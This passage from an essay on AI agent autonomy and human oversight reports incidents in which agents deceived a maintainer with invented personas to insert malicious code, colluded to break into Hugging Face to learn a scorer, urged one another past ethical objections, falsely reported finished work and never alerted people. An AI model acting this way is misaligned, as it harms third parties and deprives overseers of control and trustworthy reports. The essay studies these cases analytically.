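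In the same data, owners' descriptions of their agents seem to have determined little of what the agents posted. Only 5.8% of posts matched the agent's description more closely than 95% of random pairings did, and chance would give 5%. The trading messages probably lowered this figure, since they made up over half of all posts and would fit hardly any description. Owners may also have given instructions that weren't in the description.

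*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) finds little sustained conversation among agents and offers two explanations. The agents may only have been imitating the surface of social media, or they may be social in ways that don't look like human relationships.

### Real causes and real effects

In *Moltbook*, an essay from the site's first days, the blogger Scott Alexander asks whether the agents' posts had real causes and real effects, leaving aside whether the agents meant what they wrote. An agent's complaint that it hates working on a cryptocurrency site has a real cause if the agent does work on such a site and is more likely to complain when the work goes badly. The complaint has a real effect if the agent later picks a different project when its owner lets it choose. If an agent's religion forbids using tools on the Sabbath, one can check whether the agent stops using them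 at its ordinary job.

These tests don't require the agent to have started without a prompt, but Alexander thinks the prompt still matters. If an owner wrote "start a religion", the agent was only following an order. He looked for people who had shared their prompts and found only four examples, most of which amounted to "go viral" or "be crazy". Four is too few to generalise from, and people who gave more specific orders may have kept quiet about them. A prompt like "go viral" is a middle case, because the owner sets the goal but the agent comes up with the idea of a religion.

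His verdict was "not too real yet". The agents founded religions, political movements and businesses, then abandoned nearly all of them within days. He thinks the few projects that lasted, including Crustafarianism, probably had human help or an agent that was repeatedly prompted to continue, though he admits he has no conclusive evidence. Crustafarianism's owner claimed it happened "while I slept".

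Alexander expected this to change because he attributed the abandoned projects to the agents' short time horizons, which he estimated at about four hours and doubling every five months. Horizons have grown a great deal since, but Moltbook is a poor place to test his prediction. According to *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, the number of agents active each week peaked near 124,000 during the launch and then fell by more than 90%.

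The agents may not have needed a longer time horizon, either. Three of them discussed a strike for 1 March, about a month away, and Alexander doubted that agents with four-hour horizons could organise one. But an agent without a month-long horizon could still refuse work that day by writing the date in a file that its heartbeat prompts it to read, provided it followed the note even when its owner asked for something else.

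## When agents do what nobody asked for

Unlike Szeider's agents, most agents have a task, and they sometimes do things that the person who set it never asked for and might have forbidden. These actions are of three kinds, which differ in what would make the agent stop.

| Kind | Invented example from the invoicing repair | What would make the agent stop |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake | It deletes a folder of real invoices that it takes for test data | Learning that the invoices are real |
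| An unrequested means to a requested end | It finds a password in a file and uses it to look up the rounding rule in the owner's private accounts | Getting the rule more easily, or hearing that nobody needs the repair any more |
| An end nobody set | It collects passwords for the shop's other systems, and carries on after finishing the repair | Neither of these |

Much of what agents do is of the second kind, and most of it is harmless. Nobody asked the coding agent to search the refund code, but the programmer would hardly have objected. An unrequested means becomes a problem when the person would have refused it. An action can also be of two kinds at once, as when a false belief leads an agent to take a step that nobody wanted.

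*The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) sorts such behaviour by its cause instead. It is misuse if someone elicited it, malfunction if the model or the surrounding system failed, and misalignment if an agent that is working properly does something risky in a harmless situation. In the paper's example of misalignment, an AI system is summarising patient records in an overcrowded hospital. Because doctors are waiting, it proposes sending the records to an outside service that can process them faster. This is an unrequested means, because the system proposes sending the records only to save time.

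Chen and colleagues tested 21 models on scenarios like this one and found that many kinds of models made risky choices. But language models wrote the scenarios and judged the answers, with people checking some of the judgments. How often the models made risky choices also depended strongly on the persona the researchers gave the agent and on how real the situation seemed.

### Not knowing when to hand over

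Many of the failures that Shapira and colleagues report were mistakes. Their agents were personal assistants that ran around the clock, answered routine email and passed doubtful messages on to a person. Twenty researchers tried to make them fail. Some agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, and some reported finishing jobs they hadn't finished. One agent got into a conflict about keeping a secret. It had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email client without properly checking that the secret was gone. If the aim was to protect the secret, the agent used a means nobody had asked for and also made a mistake.

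Shapira and colleagues rated their agents on team member Reuth Mirsky's scale, which runs from L0 (no autonomy) to L5 (full autonomy). They placed the agents at L2, where an agent can carry out well-defined sub-tasks such as sending email. An L3 agent would also recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand over to a person.

The same agents readily asked for instructions, but an agent can ask for help when it is stuck and still not notice that it is about to do something it should leave to its owner. The agent that disabled its email client wasn't stuck, because it had found what looked like a solution. The study can't show how common such failures are, since the researchers were looking for them and needed only one example.

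### Real people in a simulated challenge

In late July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. A typical challenge is to find a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, across 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the maintainer, and when someone publicly questioned the code, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

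Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI concludes that it did so to solve the challenge. The agent may also have been mistaken about whom it was deceiving, which matters because lying to a character in an exercise is different from lying to a stranger. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent wrote that GitHub, the site that hosts the project, was probably "genuinely real", yet apparently took the developers for part of the exercise. According to AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that its targets were real people.

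### The attack on Hugging Face

Earlier that month, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given them tasks from a test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, known as a flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to work separately.

METR sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study what happened. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them, more than half, joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so only a few percent took part in the exchange.

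ExploitGym's developers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks, in which nobody could exploit the software through the specified flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But after reading the ExploitGym paper, they concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags days earlier.

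The attack was therefore a means to an end, and it was based on a mistake. It is less clear that OpenAI had requested that end. OpenAI had asked the agents to exploit a flaw, but many of them could not, and they pursued a passing score instead, which is what training rewards. OpenAI found that attempts to look for hidden files and probe the test's machinery had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had reinforced these attempts. Passing was a derived goal, but it probably came more from training than from the prompt.

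The help that agents gave one another is the best candidate for a goal nobody set. Some risked failing their own task, or ended their run early, so that others could learn something about the scorer. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writes that agents were often eager to help even when it did nothing for their own task. Many of them had already seen the flag and thought the scorer would fail them for it, so they had little to lose. But one agent with a very large budget left hesitated, and went ahead only after others urged it to. Another agent wrote that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary".

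Even this behavior probably came from training. OpenAI trains some agents to work together on a shared task, and it believes the habit spread to agents that were supposed to work alone. But nobody had made helping the group a goal for these runs.

The agents' written reasoning makes it hard to believe an early report by Fortune (2026) that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". The report also quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In the version of the investigation published by Redwood Research, agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and the investigators found none that concluded it was allowed. One agent wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators checked this point in only 10 to 30 transcripts and relied heavily on AI systems to read them.

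### Agents as plot extenders

In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026), the philosopher Ken Archer, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra, a student at Oxford, deny that such incidents are rebellion. They argue that the idea of a rogue AI contains a contradiction. Such an AI would have to be intelligent enough to cope with anything it met in the world, yet unable to notice that carrying out its instructions had become absurd. A chess engine can't notice this either, but its goal is fixed and it only ever faces legal positions.

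When people meet an unexpected failure, they can ask whether it is only an obstacle or a sign that the plan itself makes no sense. Archer and Suhendra consider this questioning essential to general intelligence, and they think it is how people come to be responsible for a plan that someone else gave them.

They call language models "plot extenders". A model learns from text in which people have already formed the concepts and plans, and it continues whatever story the context has begun. It cannot experience the story as absurd, so it cannot make the story its own. Giving it tools, a body or the ability to learn from results would not by itself change this. On this view, apparent rebellion shows a limit of the model's generality.

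Others have reached similar conclusions. In *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, the political scientist Henry Farrell restates an argument he made with three colleagues that language models are cultural and social technologies, not "intelligent, autonomous agents". Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) argues that stories about AI with a will to survive reveal more about people than about language models.

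The idea of a plot extender fits much of what happened at OpenAI. A person who finds that a task is impossible will usually go back to whoever assigned it, but agents with impossible tasks rarely gave up. In one case, an agent wrote that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and carried on. The newest message in its prompt seems to have outweighed its earlier objection.

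The supposed contradiction is less convincing. If general intelligence by definition includes questioning one's plans, then a system that never does so isn't fully general, but it can still be general enough to break into a company. Archer and Suhendra accept that AI poses risks, so their disagreement with people who talk about rogue AI is partly about terminology.

### Agents that stopped

Models do sometimes question or refuse a task. Claude Code often stops to ask its user which approach to take. The agents in Shapira and colleagues' study refused to help someone forge the sender of an email, and rejected some attempts to manipulate them. A few of OpenAI's agents read what the others were doing and left. One of them called the others' actions "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset, and the agent that had suggested it gave it up.

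Archer and Suhendra could answer that refusing is also a familiar plot. Many stories have characters who refuse to go along with a crime, and developers train models to turn down harmful requests, so an agent that stops may have continued a different story. This is possible, but it weakens their argument. If an agent is continuing a plot whether it carries on or stops, their theory doesn't predict which it will do. The theory then becomes a claim about what models can experience, and the incidents are no longer evidence for it.

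The evidence better supports the weaker claim that models can question a task but that their doubts often have little effect. According to Redwood Research, ethical concerns rarely limited what the agents did. No agent alerted a person. The investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six in which an agent considered doing so. One agent that found exposed passwords wrote that reporting them was not its task.

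It is also unclear whether the agents' persistence is a lasting limit of language models or a habit from training. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising broken tasks, asking for clarification and stopping safely. If the new training also works on kinds of tasks it didn't include, the persistence was probably a habit.

### Autonomy for practical purposes

On another reading, an agent is autonomous for practical purposes if it forms and pursues sub-goals that nobody gave it, whether or not it could have questioned its plot. Hugging Face had to deal with hundreds of agents pursuing goals that no person had assigned. Its engineers would have had the same work if those goals had been the agents' own in the sense that theories of self-government require. OpenAI comes close to this view when it writes of "dangerous actions that no human directed".

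Cotra, who had expected to find a few agents stealing answers, draws the most alarming conclusion. After the investigation, she wrote that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, compared with the cheating known six months earlier. A commenter on her essay doubted that "rogue agency" was the right description, since sending messages and hiding information may just have been useful ways to complete the task. Someone who holds the practical view can agree with the commenter, because that view includes no claim about where the goals came from.

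The practical view covers too much. The agent that repaired the invoices also formed a sub-goal nobody had given it, which was to make invoices and refunds agree. Distinguishing this from an attack on another company requires a stricter condition, that the person would have refused the sub-goal and the agent had good reason to know this. OpenAI's agents meet this condition, since many of them wrote that the attack was out of scope. The AISI agent may not meet it, if it really believed the developers were part of the exercise.

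### How much the evaluations contributed

Both evaluations made such behaviour more likely. OpenAI ran its tests with reduced safeguards and without the monitoring it uses on much of its other work. It later found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym "can drop over 100x" with ChatGPT's usual harness and system prompt. AISI gave the agents open internet access, switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and did not tell the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the task.

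So a model's tendency to go beyond its task depends heavily on the text and software around it. But even a hundredfold drop may leave a problem. If 10% of runs led to an attack in the test set-up and 0.1% did in the usual one, 20,000 runs in the usual set-up would still produce 20 attacks, and a single agent could be enough to cause a problem if it shares what it finds.

A set-up that allows an action doesn't explain why an agent takes it, and AISI's figures show that the model mattered too. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%), while five other models took none in 44 runs. Agents took some of these actions in runs where they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. The runs were not independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so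 the comparison between models is rough.

### Telling the readings apart

Researchers could learn more from a closed simulation by telling some of the agents, partway through a run, that the scorer had accepted their answers, and seeing whether those agents kept gathering access for the group. This resembles the experiment in which Kenton and colleagues break the link between a mouse's position and the cheese. An agent that stopped would have been using the access as a means. If it continued, the access might have become an end, or the earlier messages in its prompt might still be influencing it.

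To separate these two possibilities, the researchers could give the same model a fresh prompt and similar opportunities, without the earlier messages or any mention of a group. If the goal disappeared, "plot extender" would be a good description. If the goal came back under many different prompts, including prompts for unrelated work, it would have to come from the trained model rather than from a story in the context, and anyone running the agent would have to expect it whatever prompt they wrote.

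Testing Archer and Suhendra's main claim requires a different task, one that has become pointless in a way training didn't cover. Suppose the agent repairing the invoices finds a letter in the files showing that the shop closed last year. A plot extender would be expected to fix the rounding anyway. If agents regularly stopped to ask whether anybody still wanted the repair, and acted on the answer, the claim that they can't question a plan would be hard to defend.

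The researchers would need to know what training had rewarded to run any of these tests. METR wants investigators of such incidents to find out whether the behaviour came from particular training runs and whether the agent would have done worse things in other circumstances, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI has quarantined the model that led the attack, so outsiders would need the company's help to run these tests on it.

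## Whether a person in the loop still improves the work

The programmer has to read the agent's repair to the invoicing program before it goes to the shop, because the agent may have made a mistake. If agents keep improving, she may eventually read repairs for months without finding anything wrong, and her review would then only delay them.

### The argument from falling errors

People who think the human in the loop is temporary usually argue that people check AI systems' work because the systems make errors, and that as errors become rarer, checking will eventually take more effort than it saves. Licklider also expected his human-computer partnership to be temporary. The growing time horizons METR has measured support the claim that errors are becoming rarer, at least for well-defined software tasks.

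A reviewer can also introduce errors. For example, she might catch 60% of an agent's bad changes but spoil 2% of the good ones by trying to correct them.

| Out of 1,000 changes (invented numbers) | Agent wrong 20% of the time | Agent wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Bad changes before review | 200 | 20 |
| Bad changes she catches | 120 | 12 |
| Good changes she spoils | 16 | about 20 |
| Bad changes after review | 96 | about 28 |

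Review reduces the number of errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × f

where e is the agent's error rate, c is the share of bad changes the reviewer catches and f is the share of good changes she spoils. With these numbers, she breaks even when the agent is wrong about 3.2% of the time. Below that, the shop would have fewer errors without her, even if her time cost nothing.

This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If one of the twelve changes she catches would have deleted every invoice, she is worth keeping even though she spoils twenty others. The calculation also assumes that a change is good or bad regardless of what she thinks of it. That is true of a wrong tax total, but less clearly so of a choice between two acceptable rounding rules.

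### Systems that act and systems that advise

Competition may remove people from the loop before the errors are gone. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) responds to a proposal to make AI safe by building only "tools". A tool works out the best action and displays it, as Google Maps does with a route, and a person decides whether to carry it out, while an agent carries it out itself. Branwen argues that agents will outcompete tools because they save time and because acting makes them more intelligent.

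The argument about time relies on Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can gain from speeding up only part of it:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)

Here h is the share of the time that the person takes, and s is how many times faster the machine becomes. Suppose the agent spends 40 minutes on the invoicing repair and the programmer spends 20 minutes reading it, so h is one third. An agent ten times as fast would cut the total from 60 minutes to 24. An infinitely fast one would cut it to 20, and any further cut would have to come from the programmer's part. In Branwen's example, a person accounts for half the delay in a high-speed trading system, so speeding up the rest of it can at most double its speed.

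If speed matters enough, a company might therefore replace the person with a system that is faster but otherwise worse. Branwen mentions the trading firm Knight Capital, whose software lost money faster than people could work out what was wrong. More people in the loop might have prevented the losses, but he thinks no firm could have kept that many people in the loop and stayed competitive. So a company's decision to remove people doesn't show that they had stopped improving the work.

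Branwen's second argument is that a system learns more if it can choose what to look at and try things out. In the invoicing repair, for example, a system that could only advise would have had to ask the programmer to run the test and wait for her to paste in the result. He adds that an agent can always decline to act, so it should do at least as well as a tool. He grants that this assumes the agent has had enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, which the agents that attacked Hugging Face had apparently not learned.

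Both arguments are about who carries out the work. Branwen writes that "we want to be at our destination without doing any driving", but in this example a person still chooses where to go.

### Human-computer teams in chess

Chess is the best test of the argument from falling errors, because computers surpassed people at it decades ago. In 1998, a year after he lost to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in "advanced chess", in which each player could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. He later wrote that the computer had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

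Eight "freestyle" tournaments followed between 2005 and 2008, open to people, programs and teams of both. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that a team of people and programs won every one, although the programs were already stronger than any person. Players said it helped to know where their program was weak.

The person's share of the work shrank over these years. By Branwen's account, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters let the computer do most of the playing and chose among its suggestions. From around 2007, teams increasingly lost because the person made a mistake, sometimes just a slip of the mouse. Teams could still win the tournaments, since a few people may have helped their programs while many others made theirs play worse.

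Shoresh and Loewenstein simulated such teams to find out why they work. One partner was Maia, a program that imitates human players rated about 1900, which is strong but below master level. The other was Leela, which learned only by playing itself. When the two disagreed on a move, a "manager" chose between them. Each arrangement played 1,000 games against a third program, scoring 1 for a win and ½ for a draw.

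| Arrangement, with two partners of similar strength | Average score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Team managed by a strong chess engine, at its best setting | 0.50 |
| Team managed by a network trained to tell which partner to trust | 0.54 |
| Team managed by an "oracle" that can simulate the opponent | 0.80 |

The trained network did better than the chess engine even though it was given only the position and not the two suggested moves. So information about the partners mattered more here than skill at chess. The engine would have scored 0.94 playing on its own, and Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that it evaluated moves as if it would play the rest of the game itself rather than leave it to the weaker partners.

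When Leela was much stronger than Maia, the engine and the trained network could no longer make the team score higher than Leela alone. The oracle still could, so the weaker partner's move was sometimes better at moments that mattered. But the oracle has to know how the opponent will reply, so no real player could do its job. A person may therefore have something to add to a far better system and still be unable to add it, because nobody can tell when to listen to them. Maia only imitates a good club player, though, and a patient expert might do better.

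Correspondence chess players have days for each move and may use engines. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, describes his experience in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). As recently as 2017, he won a game with a move that people and machines had missed because it seemed to lose a piece. He thought of it himself and confirmed it with a computer. Engines are much stronger now, and strong tournaments regularly end without any wins. Edwards took the world title with two wins, one of them due to a clerical error.

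In one game of that final, he spent 37 moves getting his opponent to advance a pawn one square. He believed he could force it further, but this would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, which is enough for a draw under the rules. He tried something else and drew anyway. Edwards thinks long manoeuvres like this may be the main hope left for people.

The draws don't prove that people contribute nothing, since two very good teams would also draw. The right comparison is between a strong player with an engine and the same engine alone, with equal time. In an online discussion, *do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, a former highly ranked player argues that people still help by finding mistakes in opening books and comparing several engines, though this takes them a lot of time, but he doesn't offer results. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini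 and Pareschi, 2026) classified 84 recent studies that used chess and found only seven that assessed whether people and machines complement each other, none of which studied language models. So the person's contribution to top-level chess is now small, but it is not known to be zero.

### What carries over from chess

Chess suits the argument from falling errors unusually well because the rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, and everyone agrees who won. An engine can therefore play itself millions of times and learn from each result without asking anyone. It also doesn't have to find out what its user wants, since the goal is always to win.

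Some other work has these features to a fair degree. We can measure whether a program runs faster, and we can check a forecast of tomorrow's temperature by tomorrow night. But the tax rules the invoicing program follows may change, the programmer doesn't know everything her colleagues know, and the shop's owner and its customers may disagree about what counts as a good repair.

Even in chess, people still have to decide what the game should be like. As draws became the usual result, the international correspondence chess federation began considering a new tiebreak to encourage more competitive play, according to Edwards. An engine can't settle this by playing better, because the players first have to say what they would enjoy.

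### When the person is the weaker partner

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments from many fields, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments gave 370 comparisons. The paper distinguishes "augmentation", in which a person with AI does better than a person without it, from "synergy", in which the combination does better than either alone.

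On average there was augmentation but no synergy. Differences were measured with Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by how much individual results vary.

| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Person with AI, against whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
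| The same, in tasks of deciding between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in tasks of creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The positive result for creation tasks could be due to chance, since it comes from only 34 comparisons, but the difference between creation and decision tasks probably isn't. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that writing text or making a picture includes routine parts that a person can leave to the machine. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the machine each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice.

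Whether a person improves an AI's work can depend on which of them is better at the task alone. In one experiment, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. In telling fake hotel reviews from real ones, people alone were right 55% of the time, and people with the AI 69%, four percentage points below the AI alone. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

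If that is right, the person's contribution turns negative once the machine is clearly better, as in the example of the overeager reviewer, rather than fading to zero as AI improves. An's trainees could all have improved with AI tools, as most people in these experiments did, even if the tools alone would have done better.

All of these experiments predate the agents that people use in 2026. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output. Only three experiments assigned the person and the machine separate parts of the job beforehand, and their average result was slightly positive, but they provide far too little data to rely on. The analysis also left out tasks that neither the person nor the machine could do alone. The averages are a poor guide to agents, because working with an agent that hands over a finished repair after forty minutes is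 different from working with a program that labels a photograph. The finding about relative skill seems more likely to apply to agents, because it depends on a person's ability to spot errors and not on how the machine produces them.

### Code that nobody comments on

Software companies are beginning to learn what happens when agents produce more than people can check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of accepted pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a program. Colleagues normally review these changes before they are added.

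The company roughly reached its goal after ten months. AI use explains only part of the rise in output, and He and colleagues estimate that it raised a developer's output by a factor of about 1.5. Reviewing did not keep up with the increase.

| Measure | Before the goal | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21 | 44 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
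| Share that an automated system reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share on which a reviewing person wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

The number of pull requests tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many as before without comment. Review had become the slow step, as one would expect from Amdahl's law, and the company got around this by giving much of the reviewing to machines.

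Supporters of the argument from falling errors can point out that nothing obviously went wrong. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. If people had been catching many serious errors, these figures should have got worse as they stopped checking.

But the figures are crude. He and colleagues warn that the figures miss defects nobody has noticed, service failures, and code that will be hard to change in two years. People also reverse fewer changes if they no longer read them. The company chose which changes to label as AI-written and had unlimited budgets for AI tools, so its experience may not be typical. It could learn more by randomly assigning some changes to careful human review, then comparing the number of failures a year later.

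Light review also occurs in open-source projects, where most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without explicit review, according to *On Autopilot?* (2026). Contributors who didn't own the code they were changing got approval faster than core members, the reverse of the usual pattern for human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. He et al. found no such increase, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to acceptance.

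Someone who approves a change without reading it isn't improving the work. So evidence about reviewers who have run out of time doesn't show what they could add if they had an hour for each change.

### Research papers that their judges rejected

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) looked at work with no test to pass. It used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One was about the characters that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data no longer resemble a model's training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, and further credit for experiments. The original papers' authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

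The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People fixed a bug in the harness, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Both papers still failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' first ideas were good, and resembled the ones the original papers had started from. But the agents dropped these ideas after small, weak experiments and fell back on less interesting claims. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The agents' AI reviewers made many of the same criticisms as the human experts and repeatedly recommended rejection. The agents responded by adding caveats. They treated the fatal objections as about equal in importance to the minor ones, and neither agent started again, although both had more than half of their budget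 for model calls left.

Here, people supplied judgment about which problems mattered and when to give up on an approach. METR's staff found something similar when none of the AI-designed tests they examined was useful. In both cases, the system could do each step of the work but failed at deciding which steps were worth doing.

This evidence comes from two papers. The reviewers had already answered the papers' questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw nearly all the same failures, except that this agent spent its money too fast instead of too slowly. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had limited its abilities in this kind of research.

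None of this shows that the judgment has to come from a person. The agents did worse in earlier trial runs without extended reasoning, so their research improves with more thinking, and a later model might learn to abandon a bad approach. Someone who argues from falling errors can treat poor judgment as one more kind of error that will become rarer like the others.

### Choices that are not errors

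The case for keeping a person in the loop is stronger for choices that an agent could not settle however skilled it was. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers build systems in which people and agents work together before they aim for autonomy, and that they measure progress by how well agents work with people rather than how long they manage without them. Its reasons are that agents make things up, that they misread ambiguous instructions, and that nobody is clearly accountable for what they do alone.

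Accountability doesn't depend on whether a person improves the work. The first reason is just the starting point of the argument from falling errors, and Zou and colleagues call full autonomy "premature", which suggests that it may be appropriate later. They also concede that researchers rarely measure how much time people spend giving feedback. That time was the scarce resource at the company He and colleagues studied.

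The reason about ambiguity covers two situations. In the first, an instruction is unclear, but the person meant something specific. If the programmer writes "fix the tax test" and the program has two tax tests, a better agent could work out from the context which one she means. This kind of ambiguity would go away as agents make fewer errors.

At other times the person hasn't decided. The programmer had no view about rounding tax per item or per invoice, because she didn't know the program did both. If tax law allows either, a more capable agent can't find the right answer by investigating further. It can list the consequences, such as which customers would pay a cent more, but somebody still has to prefer one set to the other. Engelbart's architect was in the same position when the computer showed him the glare from his window.

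One could reply that an agent might predict her preference. It could read her past decisions and learn that she always favours whatever causes fewer complaints from customers. A good secretary does this, and an agent that guessed right 99 times in 100 would rarely need to ask. But this only works for preferences that already exist or that follow from ones she has. People often find out what they want by looking at the options, and may want something different if someone else picks the options for them. When several people are affected, such as the owner, the accountant and the customers, there may be no answer to predict until they have talked to one another. (Whether they should have the last word even over a perfect prediction is a question about authority, not about the quality of the work.)

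Open-ended work keeps producing such choices. After a repair, someone has to decide whether to refund customers who paid too much, and then how far back the refunds should go. Unger and Narayanan want agents that people can follow and interrupt, which makes most sense for this kind of work, where a person learns what she wants as the work goes on.

### Checking and choosing

A person in the loop may check an agent's work for errors or choose between acceptable options, and only the checking becomes less useful as agents make fewer errors. A company could measure how much of each its reviewers do by sorting their comments into corrections and preferences. If agents are improving, corrections should become rarer, but preferences might stay as common.

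| Task | What makes a result wrong | What a person adds as systems improve |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a chess move | The rules, and who wins | Very little, since she can't tell when the engine is wrong |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | Whether the reviewer really stayed there | Less than nothing, if she often overrules a better system |
| Making a failing test pass | The test | Less and less |
| Keeping a program easy to change | How much trouble later changes cause | Unclear, because the results take years to appear |
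| Answering an open research question | The evidence, and what other researchers find worth knowing | For now, a sense of which weaknesses are fatal |
| Choosing between two lawful rounding rules | Nothing, until somebody says what the shop wants | The choice itself |

The argument from falling errors holds for the first three tasks, at least where mistakes aren't catastrophic, but not for the last. It partly holds for research, because better judgment could replace much of what the experts supplied to Kirgis and colleagues, but what researchers want to know is partly up to them.

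Most real jobs combine the two. The invoicing repair took forty minutes, and the programmer might need another twenty to read it. Almost all of that reading is checking, which a better agent would make unnecessary. Choosing a rounding rule would take her perhaps ten seconds, if the agent recognized that the choice was hers and asked. Her share of the time could therefore fall close to zero, even though she would still make a decision that affects what customers pay.

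## Whether a person would still be needed if the system did better

Suppose a later agent is better than the programmer at both repairing the invoicing program and finding faults in its own repairs. The shop would no longer need her to check the work. It might still need a person to say what it wants, to answer for the outcome, or to stop the agent, and different people could do these jobs.

### Saying what is wanted

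The argument for keeping someone to say what is wanted goes like this:

1. An agent does well or badly only by some standard of what people want.
2. People have to set that standard, because skill at a task doesn't determine what the task is for.
3. So however skilled the agent becomes, a person has to say what is wanted.

This argument supports less human involvement than it may seem to. It gives the programmer a reason to choose the end, such as correct invoices. But if the agent is better at finding the means, the argument gives the programmer no reason to approve each step, such as replacing an outdated library. Similarly, a patient who wants to garden again decides whether to have a knee operation and leaves the stitches to the surgeon.

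The two are harder to separate when a means has drawbacks that people care about. The patient would want a say if the most reliable repair meant six months in bed, and the programmer might want one about the rounding rule.

People seem to treat ends and means differently. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which show what the agent is working toward, but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Plans also contain means, though, and some users may reject a plan because it is technically poor.

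A serious objection is that choosing ends could become a formality. The shop's requests might get broader over the years:

- "Round tax once per invoice."
- "Fix the failing test."
- "Keep the invoices correct."
- "Run the shop well."
- "Do whatever is best for me."

Almost anyone would agree to the last request, so the agent learns nothing from it about the person who makes it. The agent would have to use her messages, her past decisions or the preferences of similar people to work out what she wants. Her wishes would still guide it, but she would hardly be choosing anything, and her approval would be a formality.

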